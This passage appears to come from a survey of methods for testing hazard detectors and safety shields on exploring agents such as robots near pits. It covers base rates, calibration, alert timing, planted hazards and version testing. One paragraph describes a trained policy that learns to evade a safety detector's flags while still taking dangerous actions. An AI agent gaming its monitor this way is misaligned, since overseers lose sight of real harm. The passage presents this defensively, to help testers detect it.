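Only 95 of the 2,093 flags are right, about 4.5%, because dangerous actions are rare. If half the actions in the test set were dangerous, about 98% of the same detector's flags would be right. Overall accuracy is also misleading, since this detector classifies 98% of actions correctly, while one that never flagged anything would score 99.9%. A tester should report the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately, then use them to calculate the number of flags from how common dangerous actions are where the agent will be used.

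Whether 1,998 false alarms are acceptable depends on how many points the robot loses by responding to each flag. Suppose every action has the same returns as the fork, where a safe crossing returns 20, the pit −50 and the known path 10. If the robot refuses every flagged action, it gains 60 points on each of the 95 dangerous ones but loses 10 on each of the 1,998 safe ones, a net loss of 14,280. Refusing would gain points overall only if the pit returned less than about −200. If the robot instead loses 1 point to check each flagged action with a perfect camera, and refuses only the dangerous ones, it gains 3,607 points overall.

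The catch rate also leaves out timing. Wang and colleagues measure the delay from the start of the hazard to the first usable alert, and the delay from that alert until the intervention takes effect. Suppose a robot moving at 1 metre per second first sees a pit from 2 metres away. If the alert takes 1.5 seconds and the brakes start working 0.7 seconds later, the robot falls into the pit even though the detector caught the danger.

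### Checking the predictions themselves

If an agent predicts a 1% risk for each of 10,000 actions, about 100 should end in harm. The total can match this even if the predictions are badly wrong for some kinds of action. Suppose 9,000 of the actions are on open ground and cause 10 harms, while 1,000 are near pits and cause 90. The true risk near pits is then 9%, nine times the prediction. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend checking calibration separately for each kind of hazard, each distance into the future and each level of predicted severity.

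Screening makes this check harder because the agent doesn't carry out the actions it flags, so nobody sees their results. Wang and colleagues suggest taking a fixed set of candidate actions from the same starting state and running each one in both the agent's model and an independent simulator or controlled testbed. The tester can then count the dangerous actions that the model rated safe and the safe ones it rated dangerous. The loss from a wrong choice is the reference value of the best feasible action minus that of the action the model ranked highest. If the robot's model ranks the shortcut highest and the simulator shows a pit, the loss is 10 − (−50) = 60. None of the studies in the survey establishes this proposal as a standard protocol.

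A simpler test is to change the proposed action and see whether the model's prediction changes. A model trained on recordings in which the driver always braked for pedestrians might predict that the car will stop even if the agent proposes to accelerate. Its predictions would match the recordings perfectly, but they would be useless for screening out dangerous actions.

Testers can plant hazards to supply the dangerous examples that ordinary operation rarely provides. If a tester hides 100 pits and the detector finds 95, the 95% confidence interval for the share it misses runs from about 2% to 11%. The pits must differ from one another and from those used in training. The tester also has to adjust the results for how often pits occur in real operation, as explained above.

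To test for dangers that nobody thought of, a tester can remove the true model from the agent's set. At a simulated fork with a pit, the tester deletes model B. The robot is then certain of model A, expects a return of 20 and, without another safeguard, crosses. A second safeguard, such as a check on how far the situation is from its training data, should still make it hesitate. If the danger gives some earlier sign, the tester can also count how many wrong predictions it takes before the agent stops relying on its models.

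Changing the environment, as Kenton and colleagues did with their lava grids, tests whether an agent's caution carries over to new settings. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting results for new maps, objects and physical behaviour separately from results on a random split of familiar data. They also separate ordinary conditions, natural changes, rare hazards and deliberate attacks, because a good average across all four could hide failure on one.

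### How good results can mislead

Ensemble members that learned from the same data may agree and all be wrong. A tester can detect this by plotting disagreement against prediction error on unfamiliar cases and looking for low disagreement where errors are large. Löhr and colleagues' image tests showed this pattern. The simulator used to judge the agent can also omit the same hazards as the agent's models. If neither includes ice, the test will not reveal that the agent slips on it.

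A policy can also learn to avoid the detector's flags while still taking dangerous actions. Suppose the agent in the example above is penalized for every flag during training until it no longer proposes any of the 95 dangerous actions that the detector catches. It now proposes 5 dangerous actions instead of 100, which is an improvement, but the detector catches none of them. If those 5 earn high rewards, further training will make them more common. Flags then become rarer while an independent count of harm stays level or rises. To detect this, the tester needs a second detector that played no part in training, and must measure the first detector's catch rate again on the new policy's actions.

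Some agents are safe only because they hardly explore, and violation counts alone do not reveal this. In Brorholt and colleagues' gravity-well environment, updating the shield every 250 episodes produced a final policy that was never unsafe but earned an average reward of −2.3, compared with 19.9 for the agent whose shield used the true probabilities. In another environment, a map of visited states showed that an agent using single estimates instead of intervals almost never left the area around its starting point.

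Tuning can change which method looks best. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered one general PPO setting from 0.3 to 0.1, the reward of three safe methods on a box-pushing task rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, passing that of FOCOPS. Tuning can also hide harm, because a team that tries 30 settings on a physical robot and publishes only the cost rate of the best run leaves out the crashes from the other 29.

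Most studies test only one version of a system, which Wang and colleagues identify as the largest gap in testing deployed systems. An update can change the model's predictions, its ranking of actions and the point at which an alarm should sound, all at once. An agent that learns by exploring keeps updating itself, so a clean safety record from last month is for a policy it no longer uses. Wang and colleagues recommend freezing each version before testing, comparing it with the previous one on a fixed set of cases plus any newly discovered hazards, and checking that the old version can be restored in time if the new one fails.
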